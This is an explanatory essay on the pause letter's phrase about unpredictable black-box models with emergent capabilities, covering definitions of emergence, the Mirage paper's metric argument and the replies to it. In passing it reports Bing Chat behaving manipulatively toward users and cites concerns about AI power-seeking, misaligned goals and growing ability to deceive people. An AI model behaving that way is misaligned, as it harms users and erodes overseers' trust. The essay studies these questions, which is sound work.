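# The Pause Letter's Phrase "Unpredictable Black-Box Models with Emergent Capabilities" and the Dispute over It

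## What the letter said and what its words could mean

In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from new technology since 2014, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released that model about a week earlier. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. The signatories included Elon Musk, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The letter had 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023.

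FLI's staff wrote the text. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, they consulted experts such as Bengio and Russell and the heads of several organisations that work on AI. The other signatories first heard of the letter when FLI approached them, so Musk's or Harari's understanding of "emergent" is no guide to what the drafters meant. The date printed on the letter is a little early. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), from the research institute that Bengio founded, gives 29 March as the day he co-signed, which is also the day newspapers picked up the story.

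### Where the phrase stands

The disputed phrase comes after the demand for a pause, in a sentence that limits that demand. FLI wrote that it was not asking for a pause on AI development in general, only for laboratories to step back from a dangerous race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". A group building a small model for reading X-rays, for example, could conclude that FLI was not asking it to stop. FLI's case for the pause rests mostly on other concerns: propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control over civilisation, and the lack of adequate planning. The pause would apply to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the letter contains no test for emergence or predictability.

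The letter does not define the phrase's terms. None of its five notes is attached to the phrase, though the sentence just before it has one on legal precedent for safety requirements. The first note lists twelve works on the risks of AI, but no note cites *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), the paper that made "emergent abilities" a standard term. The closest source in the notes is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which FLI cites for a different point, that AI systems are becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. In the report's section on "risky emergent behaviors", OpenAI wrote that "novel capabilities often emerge in more powerful models" and named three that worried it: making and acting on long-term plans, gathering power and resources, and increasingly "agentic" behaviour, such as pursuing goals that nobody had concretely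 specified.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not define "emergent" in its FAQ. It came closest to a definition three weeks after the letter's date, in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for legislators. The brief attributes "unexpected (and often unknown) emergent capabilities" to general-purpose AI systems and cites Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), a survey by a researcher at New York University and the AI company Anthropic. Bowman's survey appeared in April and mentions the letter, so it cannot be the source of the phrase, but the citation does show which literature FLI had in mind when it later had to cite a source.

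In one other line, near the top of the letter, FLI described AI laboratories as racing to build digital minds that nobody, including their creators, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". "Understand" corresponds to "black-box" in the later phrase, and "predict" to "unpredictable". The earlier line adds control and leaves out emergence, so FLI could evidently state its worry about these systems without the word "emergent".

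### Language models and scale

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. As Bowman describes it, during the main phase of training, called pre-training, the model predicts each token of a text in turn, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that the actual next token would have got a higher probability. The parameters are a very large set of numbers that start out random. Nobody enters facts, such as that apples grow on trees, into them by hand. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that programmers specify how the network learns from data but not how it should produce a given result. They then have to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

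Scale means the number of parameters in a model, the amount of text it is trained on, or the amount of computation used to train it. By Bowman's figures, OpenAI's GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times as much computation to train as the first GPT, with hardly any change in design. Parameters, text and computation usually grow together but need not. Wei and colleagues note that DeepMind's Chinchilla and Gopher used similar amounts of training computation, although Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters. "Ever-larger" is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is specified. In its FAQ, FLI settled on total training computation as a good proxy for how powerful a model is. This measure was hard to apply to GPT-4 because OpenAI had published neither the model's size nor its training computation, and FLI's own brief had to rely on an outside estimate.

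### Four meanings of "emergent"

Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, counted at least four uses of "emergent" in research on language models:

1. The model has an ability that nobody explicitly trained it for.
2. The model learned the ability from its pre-training data.
3. Smaller models lack the ability and larger ones have it.
4. Smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and the change is sharp and comes at a scale nobody could foresee.

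Rogers and Luccioni object to all of these meanings. An ability learned from pre-training data is just what successful training produces, and they suggest calling it "learned". "Not explicitly trained for" could mean two things. It could mean that the training data held nothing relevant to the ability, which they say nobody has demonstrated, since there is no good method for tracing a model's output back to its data. Or it could mean only that the developers did not know the relevant data was there, in which case, they remark, training a language model is a very expensive way to discover what is on the web. Their example of this second meaning is ChatGPT's chess. It produces plausible-looking and often illegal moves, which should surprise no one because the web is full of chess transcripts.

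The third meaning is Wei and colleagues' definition. They took the general idea that a change in quantity can bring a change in kind from "More Is Different," a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. On a graph of score against scale, their emergent abilities stay close to random guessing up to some threshold and then rise well above chance. CSET notes that the one-line definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although both matter to the paper's claims. Later writers therefore had two versions to choose from. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, reports more than 5,500 citations of the paper. The sharper wording in the fourth meaning comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, the Stanford researchers who argued in April 2023 that such jumps result from how people measure the abilities.

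Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat random guessing on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not, perhaps because PaLM was trained on better data. They also warned that scoring only exact answers can make steady improvement look like a jump. They did not think this fully explained the jumps, partly because they also saw them on classification tasks, where partial credit is not an issue.

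Addition illustrates the different meanings of "emergent". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports scores on three-digit sums of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. These models were trained to predict text, so the ability is emergent in the sense that nobody explicitly trained them to add, although the training text very probably contained worked sums. The ability is also missing from the smallest model and present in the largest, as Wei's definition requires.

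It is much harder to say whether the ability appears sharply. The largest model is more than thirteen times the size of the middle one, with no model in between. Rogers and Luccioni make this complaint about the whole literature, and they expect the curve would look smooth with enough intermediate sizes. The location of the threshold is also partly a matter of judgment. Wei and colleagues say three-digit addition and subtraction emerge in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters. In the other account, the model of that size gets 8% of the additions right.

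Wei and colleagues' definition of "emergent" differs from the meaning "an ability nobody trained for." They include an experiment in which researchers gave models extra training on eight-digit addition, teaching them to write out the intermediate steps. The technique helped only models with about 40 million parameters or more, so the result counts as emergent by their definition even though the models were trained for the task. GPT-3, by contrast, set a record on a trivia test from a few examples in its prompt, with no training for that test, but Wei and colleagues do not call results of this kind emergent because the scores rose along smooth, predictable curves.

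An older meaning, from the study of complex systems, is mostly about description. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water by properties such as mass and pressure, so an engineer can use it without tracking molecules. For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence means that a system can be described in a new, more compact way that still predicts its behaviour. This need not happen abruptly. They think that very little of what language-model researchers call emergent meets this definition, and that "learning" or "compression" would usually be adequate. CSET applies the idea more broadly, to any behaviour of a whole system that is hard to infer from its parts. In that sense every ability of every neural network is emergent, so the word does not narrow FLI's phrase.

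Researchers do not always keep these meanings apart. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei says emergent abilities are worth caring about both because people cannot easily predict them from small models and because the trainer never specified them. The eight-digit sums have only the first property.

### "Unpredictable" and "black-box"

"Unpredictable" has to mean unpredictable in some respect, because one important property of these models is very predictable indeed. The average error in guessing the next token, the pre-training loss, falls along a regular curve as training grows. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss with the formula

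$$L(C) = aC^b + c,$$

where *C* is the computation spent on training, *c* is the error that remains however much computation one spends, and *a* and *b* are constants that OpenAI estimated from small models. The small models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the forecast came out very close.

People usually want to know about specific abilities, such as whether the next model will write working programs. OpenAI had some success forecasting these too. It predicted GPT-4's results on most of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But it left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Other abilities were harder to forecast. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Predictability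 and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) offers a reason why such surprises can occur even when average performance improves smoothly. Any single task is a tiny part of everything a model might be asked to continue, so performance on it can change fast while the average hardly moves.

Applied to scaling, "unpredictable" means that results from smaller models don't show when, or whether, a larger one will acquire some ability. The word can also describe how an existing model behaves. Bowman notes that Microsoft tested an early version of Bing Chat extensively before launch, yet it still behaved in bizarre and manipulative ways with the public. Even a perfect forecast of the model's exam scores would not have helped much in predicting that behavior.

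A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs anyone can observe but whose inner workings are obscure. According to Bowman, no technique in early 2023 could satisfactorily show what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model was using when it produced an output. A model's hundreds of billions of connections make this as difficult for its builders as for anyone else. Outsiders also lacked information about how GPT-4 was built, because OpenAI would not publish it. FLI's line about creators who do not understand their own systems refers to the first kind of obscurity, though its brief for legislators opens with a complaint about the second.

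None of these properties implies the others. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss without understanding how the model worked internally, so a black box can be predictable in at least one respect. A system can also be understood but unpredictable, like a double pendulum, whose governing equations physicists know but whose position they cannot predict a few minutes ahead. An abrupt change can be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. Rogers and Luccioni point out that even a simple network that sorts positive from negative reviews is a black box, because nobody can tell from its parameters what it has learned. In July 2026, *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) listed three separate things that still had no systematic mathematical theory: how networks form internal concepts, why some capabilities appear abruptly, and how to predict which forms of reasoning will emerge at a given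 scale.

### Readings the wording allows

"Unpredictable" and "black-box" describe the models, and "emergent" describes their capabilities, but this grammar leaves much of the phrase's meaning open. One can read it as a list of FLI's complaints about the largest models, each to be judged on its own evidence.

One can also read the phrase as a single complaint that the models are unpredictable because new abilities appear as they grow. "Emergent" then has something like Wei's meaning, or the sharper one, and the complaint depends largely on whether the jumps are real. A looser reading fits FLI's brief better. The brief describes emergent capabilities as "unexpected" and "often unknown", which could be true of an ability that improved gradually across six model sizes while nobody thought to test for it.

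The phrase as a whole is also ambiguous. It may describe every system more powerful than GPT-4, on the assumption that all of them would be opaque and hard to predict. Or it may refer only to those that are opaque and hard to predict. On that reading, a laboratory that could forecast and explain its next model would have had an argument for going ahead, even though the letter demanded a pause on all systems more powerful than GPT-4.

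## How the Mirage paper explains sudden abilities

On 28 April 2023, five weeks after the date on the letter, three Stanford computer scientists posted *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). They argued that models can improve steadily at a task while their published score stays near zero and then rises sharply, so the jumps need not reflect sudden changes in the models. They attributed the jumps to the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards* (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023) listed the paper as one of two Outstanding Main Track Papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that accepted 3,540 papers that year.

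The three authors use "emergent" in its sharper sense, so an ability that arrives gradually does not count. According to *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer became suspicious during a lecture when he noticed that the jumps seemed to appear under a few particular metrics. The researchers behind BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, had already seen accuracy jump on tasks where the loss did not, and had discussed whether the metric was partly responsible. Schaeffer and his co-authors turned that suggestion into equations and tested it.

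### From steady errors to a sudden score

The argument starts from the smooth fall of the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose it falls with the number of parameters *N* as a power law:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad c > 0,\ \alpha < 0.$$

Undoing the logarithm gives the chance *p* that the model gets one token right:

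$$p = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right).$$

The constant *c* (unrelated to the *c* in OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss) is the model size at which the loss equals 1 and *p* is about 37%. Because *α* is negative, a larger model has a smaller loss and a larger *p*. The Mirage paper uses the power law only as an illustration and doesn't require the loss to follow it exactly.

Suppose the task is addition and the answer is *L* tokens long. A common metric for such tasks is Exact String Match, which is 1 if the output is identical to the correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p^L*.

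The Mirage paper's alternative is Token Edit Distance, the smallest number of token additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the output into the correct answer. If we ignore additions and deletions, its expected value is the expected number of wrong tokens, *L*(1 − *p*). For the sum 100 + 278, with each digit treated as a token, the outputs 376 and 5 both score zero under Exact String Match. Under Token Edit Distance, 376 is one replacement away from the correct answer, 378. This is still a crude way to mark arithmetic, since 978 is also one replacement away but is wrong by 600.

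For a five-token answer the two metrics compare as follows:

| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all five right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.24% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

A model family that goes from 50% to 80% per token makes 1.5 fewer mistakes per answer. Its exact-match score goes up elevenfold.

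Researchers usually plot scores against size on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the size by the same factor. Suppose that each step halves the loss and that the smallest model gets 6% of tokens right. The next four models get 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%. The exact-match scores of the five models are then about 0.0001%, 0.1%, 3%, 18% and 42%. If the score axis is linear, the first two points look like zero, the third is barely above it, and the last two rise steeply. Even so, the score can go from near zero to near perfect between one model and the next only if the two are far apart in size.

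The accuracy curve bends even when the answer is a single token, because accuracy is already an exponential function of the loss, as Miranda pointed out in an interview, AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024). Requiring several correct tokens in a row makes the curve sharper.

The Mirage paper admits in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but defends it on the grounds that the resulting curves still look like the published ones. In an appendix, the paper also treats the error rate as the same for every token, which it calls empirically false, and it describes one step of the derivation as "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry". Independence matters because it determines the size of the effect. A model that forgets to carry a one may get several digits wrong at once. In the extreme case, where a model gets either every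 token right or every token wrong, 80% accuracy per token means that 80% of its answers are perfect, compared with 33% under independence, and longer answers do not bend the curve any further. Real errors presumably fall somewhere in between.

Wei and colleagues had pointed to classification tasks as evidence that a lack of partial credit could not fully explain sudden abilities. Schaeffer and his co-authors answer that the usual score for these tasks, Multiple Choice Grade, also has a threshold. It is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, models that put 40%, 45% and 49% on the correct one all score 0, and a model that puts 51% on it scores 1.

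The Brier score uses the probabilities themselves. With two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, so lower is better. For these four models it falls gradually, from 0.36 to 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24. The average grade on a whole test jumps only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size. Otherwise the steps on individual questions average out to a gradual rise.

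### Too few questions

The second cause the Mirage paper gives is that a test can have too few questions to measure a low score. In the top row of the table, the model's true exact-match score is 0.24%, or about one correct answer in 400. A test with 100 questions cannot register any score between 0% and 1%, and this model has a 78% chance of scoring zero. On 10,000 questions, it would get about 24 right. Schaeffer and colleagues call the smallest difference a test can register its resolution, and compare the problem to judging a coin from one flip, which can only suggest that the chance of heads is 0 or 1.

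Short tests are a bigger problem with exact matching, because this strict metric pushes small models' scores down towards zero, and a short test can't distinguish scores that low from zero. The Mirage paper lists a third cause, which is that the graph includes too few large models to show what happens as scores rise.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

If the explanation is right, regrading the same answers should remove the jump. The Mirage paper tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which anyone could query, using two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. According to the original GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the largest model got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications and about a quarter of four-digit sums exactly right. By the *p^L* formula, getting a quarter of sums right corresponds to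 getting about 71% of digits right if the sum has four digits, or 76% if it has five.

Under exact matching, scores jumped as models got larger when the answer was four or five digits long. When the same outputs were scored with Token Edit Distance, the scores improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, every model in the family, including the small ones, scored above chance even under exact matching. Longer answers lowered the exact-match score roughly geometrically, as *p^L* implies, and raised the number of errors roughly in proportion to length.

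This is the paper's most direct evidence, because nothing about the models changes between the two graphs. But it covers only four models. In March 2023 OpenAI's public interface offered sizes of 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was 26 times the size of the next, with no model in between. A smooth line through those points is compatible with the paper's account, but also with sudden changes somewhere between 6.7 and 175 billion. The result on small models doesn't have this weakness, because it depends only on whether those models get some sums right.

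### Jumps across BIG-Bench

Two arithmetic tasks can't show that metrics explain the many other reported jumps, so the authors turned to BIG-Bench. They looked at combinations of a task, a metric and a model family, and scored each with a formula that the BIG-Bench researchers had devised. With scores *y₁*, *y₂* and so on, ordered from the smallest model to the largest, it is

$$\frac{s\,(M - m)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}(d_1^2,\ d_2^2,\ \dots)}}.$$

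*M* is the highest score and *m* the lowest, and *s* is 1 if the highest comes from a larger model than the lowest and −1 if it comes from a smaller one. Each *d* is the difference between one score and the next (*d₁* = *y₂* − *y₁*, and so on), so the denominator is the size of a typical step. Five models scoring 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 get a value of 4, while five scoring 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50 get 49.

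Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if the jumps came from the models, they should appear under any reasonable metric. They found possible emergence under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. (The Stanford news article gives 29 metrics, 25 of them without emergence, but the paper's count is 39.) Since a high emergence score only suggests a jump, they also used the labels that Wei had assigned by hand in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. Those labels showed emergent abilities under 4 of the 39 metrics, and two of these, Multiple Choice Grade and Exact String Match, accounted for over 92% of the claimed abilities.

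The 92% figure is weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks are scored only with those two metrics, because most jumps would then appear under them whatever the cause. The Mirage paper responds that BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and that the jumps mostly don't appear under the other metrics. It also warns that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, some will look emergent by chance. It puts the number of combinations at about a million, but its own factors (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families) multiply to 88,000, which is still enough for some to look emergent by chance.

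Wei and colleagues had run a version of this check a year earlier and got a different result. They took three tasks on which models write out an answer and applied every metric BIG-Bench provides for them, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit for imperfect text, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and his co-authors partly answer this in their appendix. Their simulations show that BLEU and a variant of ROUGE fall sharply when the error rate per token rises a little, so these metrics are strict too, despite the partial credit. The appendix has no such simulation for BLEURT.

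The Mirage paper also tested the effect of switching metrics directly. This required the models' actual outputs, which its researchers could get for BIG-Bench only from LaMDA, a family of Google models. They took the tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under Multiple Choice Grade and rescored them with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared, though *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) later reported that the Brier score is not enough to make multiple-choice results predictable.

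Only eight of the 67 BIG-Bench abilities in Wei's list first appear in LaMDA, while 42 first appear in PaLM, which outsiders could not query. Wei and colleagues had examined LaMDA's loss on six of its emergent tasks. On all six, the loss was already improving in models whose scores were still at chance, which fits the Stanford explanation. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve had an "elbow" at the size where the score rose sharply. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong options separated at a certain scale, and accuracy rose there. Both findings suggest that something in the models' probabilities was changing at those sizes, even if the metric exaggerated the change.

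### Making jumps on purpose

For the last test, the authors reversed the procedure and tried to create abrupt abilities by grading more strictly. They chose image models because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported such abilities in them.

One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, trained on CIFAR100, a standard set of small photographs. The average squared error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. The Mirage paper then defined a new metric, the share of test images whose error is below some cutoff, and for particular cutoffs the networks seemed to gain the ability to rebuild images suddenly. In the other two experiments, networks classified handwritten characters and digits. Accuracy on single images improved gradually. When a network got credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly, an "emergent" ability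 appeared, especially when the graph showed few network sizes.

Miranda described this to AIhub as an interventional experiment, one that changes a single variable and observes the effect. It shows that a strict metric is enough to produce a jump in a model family that has none under the usual metric, but it can't show that the published jumps in language models arose this way. The researchers were also free to choose cutoffs that produced a jump.

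### What the authors claim

The conference version makes a weaker claim than the preprint. In the preprint, as revised in May 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that metric choice is "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the conference version, they changed this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". Both versions state that nothing in the paper should be read as claiming that large language models cannot display emergent abilities. This caveat appears in the preprint's discussion section and is the first item under limitations in the conference version.

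The final version of the Mirage paper also allows for rival explanations. One is that the loss follows a power law with a break in it, so that some abilities really do appear abruptly. The paper accepts that this could be true of some abilities while the metric explains others. Another is that language consists of many discrete subtasks and larger networks learn more of them, so a task that needs several becomes possible only once a network has learned them all. The paper calls this "a very interesting hypothesis". In Imbue's podcast episode *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024), Schaeffer said that "the jury is definitely still out" and that maybe one can get emergent abilities.

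The Mirage paper does not deny that large models can do things small ones can't. By its formula, a model whose per-token accuracy rises from 50% to 95% goes from getting a five-token answer right about 3% of the time to about 77%. Anyone who needs correct answers will notice that difference, even though the formula shows it building up gradually.

The Mirage paper's claim about predictability is weaker than its claim about sharpness. It advises anyone forecasting a model's abilities to consider the loss, the metric and the size of the test together, and says smoother metrics are probably better for forecasting. But none of its three tests forecast a larger model's score from smaller models and then checked the result. They predicted the shape of curves for models that already existed. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly objected in Quanta Magazine's *How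 Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the paper does not explain how to tell when, or under which metrics, an abrupt improvement will appear, and that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable".

In their introduction, Schaeffer and colleagues call emergent abilities especially relevant to safety because such abilities suggest that larger models might one day acquire dangerous capabilities without warning. They give this as a reason to care whether the jumps are real. They tested no dangerous capability, and they worked only from outputs and published scores, so they have no findings on whether anyone understands how the models work inside. Neither version of the paper mentions the pause letter in its text or references. Stanford's news article made that connection ten days after the preprint appeared.

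## How critics used the phrase against the letter, and the replies

Critics had attacked this part of the letter before the Mirage paper appeared. In March 2023 Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, posted a thread responding to the letter almost paragraph by paragraph. She quoted the passage containing the disputed phrase and replied that she and her co-authors had warned about the rush to ever-larger language models in late 2020, in the paper usually called "Stochastic Parrots". Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* reported her view that the risks were about power in too few hands, existing injustices made worse, and damage to the information people rely on, and had never been about "too powerful AI".

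Bender disagreed with FLI about what to fear, but she accepted part of the phrase. She had objected to "ever-larger" models before FLI did. On "black-box", she agreed that many questions remain open about how deep networks turn inputs into outputs, and added that researchers could study them better if the laboratories disclosed their training data and designs. Computing summarised her as saying that the models "are not black boxes", which is a stronger claim than she made. She did not comment specifically on "unpredictable" or "emergent".

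Other early critics made similar arguments. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote that FLI kept choosing a speculative future risk over the version already hurting people. Timnit Gebru, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", complained that FLI had cited the paper to support a claim about "human-competitive intelligence", when one of the paper's main points was that such claims do harm. If these critics are right, it hardly matters whether abilities appear suddenly, because a propagandist can flood the web with fake news using a model whose abilities everyone expected.

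### The argument in Stanford's article

In an article that Stanford HAI published on 8 May 2023, Katharine Miller described a fear that a bigger model might be an unpredictable and "potentially malevolent actor", and quoted FLI's phrase as an example of that fear. She then wrote that, according to Schaeffer, "we can perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed". That wording, including the "perhaps", is Miller's paraphrase. When quoted directly, Schaeffer said that bigger models perform better but that there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

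Miller concluded that nobody needs to worry about accidentally creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Schaeffer was a little more careful, saying that AGI might still have huge consequences for society, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

Miller did not set the argument out in steps, but it needs three premises:

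1. FLI's worry depends on abilities that appear suddenly and that nobody can foresee.
2. The sudden jumps that researchers have reported are products of the metric.
3. If an ability improves smoothly on some metric, people can foresee it.

If all three are true, the worry lapses. The Mirage paper offers evidence only for the second.

Most of the others who used the paper this way attacked emergence in general and did not quote the letter. The AI researcher Andrew Ng used it to argue against science-fiction scenarios, Mario Antoine Aoun used it in *Why there are no emergent properties in Large Language Models* in Communications of the ACM, and Rogers and Luccioni used it in their critique of the word "emergent". The US House Science Committee also wrote that Wei and colleagues' paper had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", according to CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language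 Models*.

A later critic, the University of Bath computer scientist Harish Tayyar Madabushi, used part of the phrase. In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* (2025), he wrote that fears about emergent abilities had led to calls for a six-month pause on "models with emergent capabilities". He did not name the letter, but he almost certainly meant it.

### Does the worry depend on sudden jumps?

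Miller's summary of the fear differs from FLI's. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of experts' motives for signing, quotes an earlier FLI statement that the danger comes from AI's competence, not from "malevolence or consciousness". The study takes the letter to be about "large, opaque generative models" that only a few companies build. "Black-box" refers to this opacity, which no result about metrics addresses.

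The same study does, however, describe a fear that systems like GPT-4 could harm humanity through "unexpected emergent behaviors and misaligned objectives". So the first premise isn't simply false, since some of the worry was about things nobody expected. But an ability can be unexpected for reasons unrelated to the shape of a curve. CSET gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step. This can make a model much better at mathematics with no further training, so an ability can improve sharply after release while the model's size stays the same.

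Schaeffer's remark about the whole and its parts uses emergence in another sense, the one from complex systems. CSET contrasts a car, which engineers can explain by the parts they designed, with a neural network, which they cannot explain by its parameters. The Mirage paper did not examine the models' internals, so it does not support the remark in this sense.

Tayyar Madabushi and his colleagues attacked a different meaning, abilities that a model has without explicit training. Their study, by Lu and colleagues, covered 18 language models and more than a thousand experiments. They attributed the models' apparent new abilities mostly to in-context learning (picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt), combined with memory and fluency. University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024) drew from this the sweeping conclusion that language models "remain inherently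 controllable, predictable and safe" and are highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills. The forecast about reasoning has not held up for later models. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, was more cautious even then and said the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all".

The argument from in-context learning to predictability also has a gap. Rogers and Luccioni quote an earlier description of GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt as something "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". If in-context learning surprised people, tracing other abilities to it explains those abilities without showing that anyone could have predicted them. And a model that needs clear instructions can still be dangerous if someone provides them.

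Rogers and Luccioni's own objection is that nobody has shown a model to have an ability its training data did not teach it. Even newly written test questions don't prove that a model has such an ability, because they may closely resemble something in the training text. In three popular question-answering benchmarks, about 30% of the test questions had near-duplicates in the benchmarks' own training sets, which are tiny compared with the training data of a large language model. They add that researchers had spent a year sending their trickiest test cases to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could have collected those cases for training.

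Critics are often answering more than the letter. In the abstract of the talk *A sanity check on emergent properties*, Rogers notes that people sometimes consider these properties dangerous enough to be an existential risk, and makes the same point in reply. This is a good objection to the claim that models acquire skills from nowhere, but a weaker one to FLI's complaint that developers do not know what their systems will be able to do. If GPT-4 learned a skill from text that OpenAI did not know was in the training set, the skill would still have surprised OpenAI, even though it came from the data.

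### Are the jumps only in the metric?

Wei replied to the Mirage paper in a 2023 blog post. He accepted that some abilities that jump under exact matching improve smoothly under another metric, but argued that this does not hold for every task. He cited the kinks in the loss and the jumps under partial-credit metrics that his own paper had reported.

His best example is probably the kind of reversal that GPT-4 showed on Hindsight Neglect. Wei doubted that any change of metric would make this look smooth or predictable. The Mirage paper's formula can't produce such a curve from steady improvement, because under it a higher chance of getting each token right always raises the exact-match score. The metric can exaggerate a rise but can't turn it into a fall, so something about the models' answers must have reversed direction.

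Wei also used chain-of-thought prompting as an example of a change in kind. Large models do much better when they write out their reasoning than when they answer directly, but small models do worse, apparently because their written reasoning leads them to wrong answers. A developer who tried the technique only on small models would have had good reason to drop it.

Aoun blamed the graphs as well as the metrics. On their logarithmic axes, the step from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters looks no wider than the step from 1,000 to 10,000. He argued that on an ordinary axis, the rate of improvement would appear almost constant. He has a point about three-digit addition. In the scores Krakauer and colleagues report, GPT-3 models gain about one percentage point per extra billion parameters between 6 and 13 billion, and less than half a point per extra billion between 13 and 175 billion, so the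 line is flatter over the range described as a "jump".

But Wei redrew one of his own graphs with a linear axis, and the score still rose sharply between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He also defended the logarithmic axis on practical grounds. Laboratories enlarge their models by multiples. Google's PaLM, for example, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, each roughly eight times the last. When a laboratory trains its next model, it therefore sees the change over a whole multiple, which can be large even if the gain per parameter is modest.

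Wei thought the objection about missing intermediate sizes was reasonable in theory, since a single extra parameter seems unlikely to take a model from guessing to 90% accuracy. But he answered that performance is flat below some size and rises above it, and extending the flat part does not show where the rise begins. The Mirage paper partly answers this, because its longer arithmetic tests showed that the small models' performance was not really flat at zero. On those tasks, a forecaster with enough test questions would at least have had a slope to extrapolate from.

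Rogers and Luccioni found the Mirage paper convincing on this point. The paper had produced similar jumps in a shallow autoencoder, a very simple network, so Rogers and Luccioni asked whether the jumps reflected anything special about language models or were just a property of the metric. This result is evidence against treating emergence as a mysterious feature of large models. It is a weaker reply to a worry about surprise, since a threshold that surprises people in a simple network can also surprise them in a large one.

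### Does smooth progress make abilities foreseeable?

Ng stated the third premise more confidently than anyone. In a 2024 letter to his newsletter's readers, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, he described how his five-year-old daughter recruited her three-year-old brother to mislead him at hide-and-seek. He overheard the plan because she giggled and whispered it too loudly. Ng expects AI's ability to deceive people to grow just as gradually, and is sure that "we will see it coming from far away". He compares a strict metric to a combination lock, which stays locked until every digit is right.

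The improvement in these graphs is gradual relative to model size, though, so they don't show how long people have to react. If a laboratory multiplies its training computation by ten between one model and the next, an ability that follows a smooth curve can still go from useless to useful in a single release. In Ng's own example, the program AlphaGo improved gradually for years, yet, as he says, its victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol still surprised the public. He also says his confidence depends on people continuing to probe AI systems for dangerous behaviour and monitor their abilities. FLI wanted shared safety protocols and outside audits partly because it did not trust the laboratories to do this unprompted.

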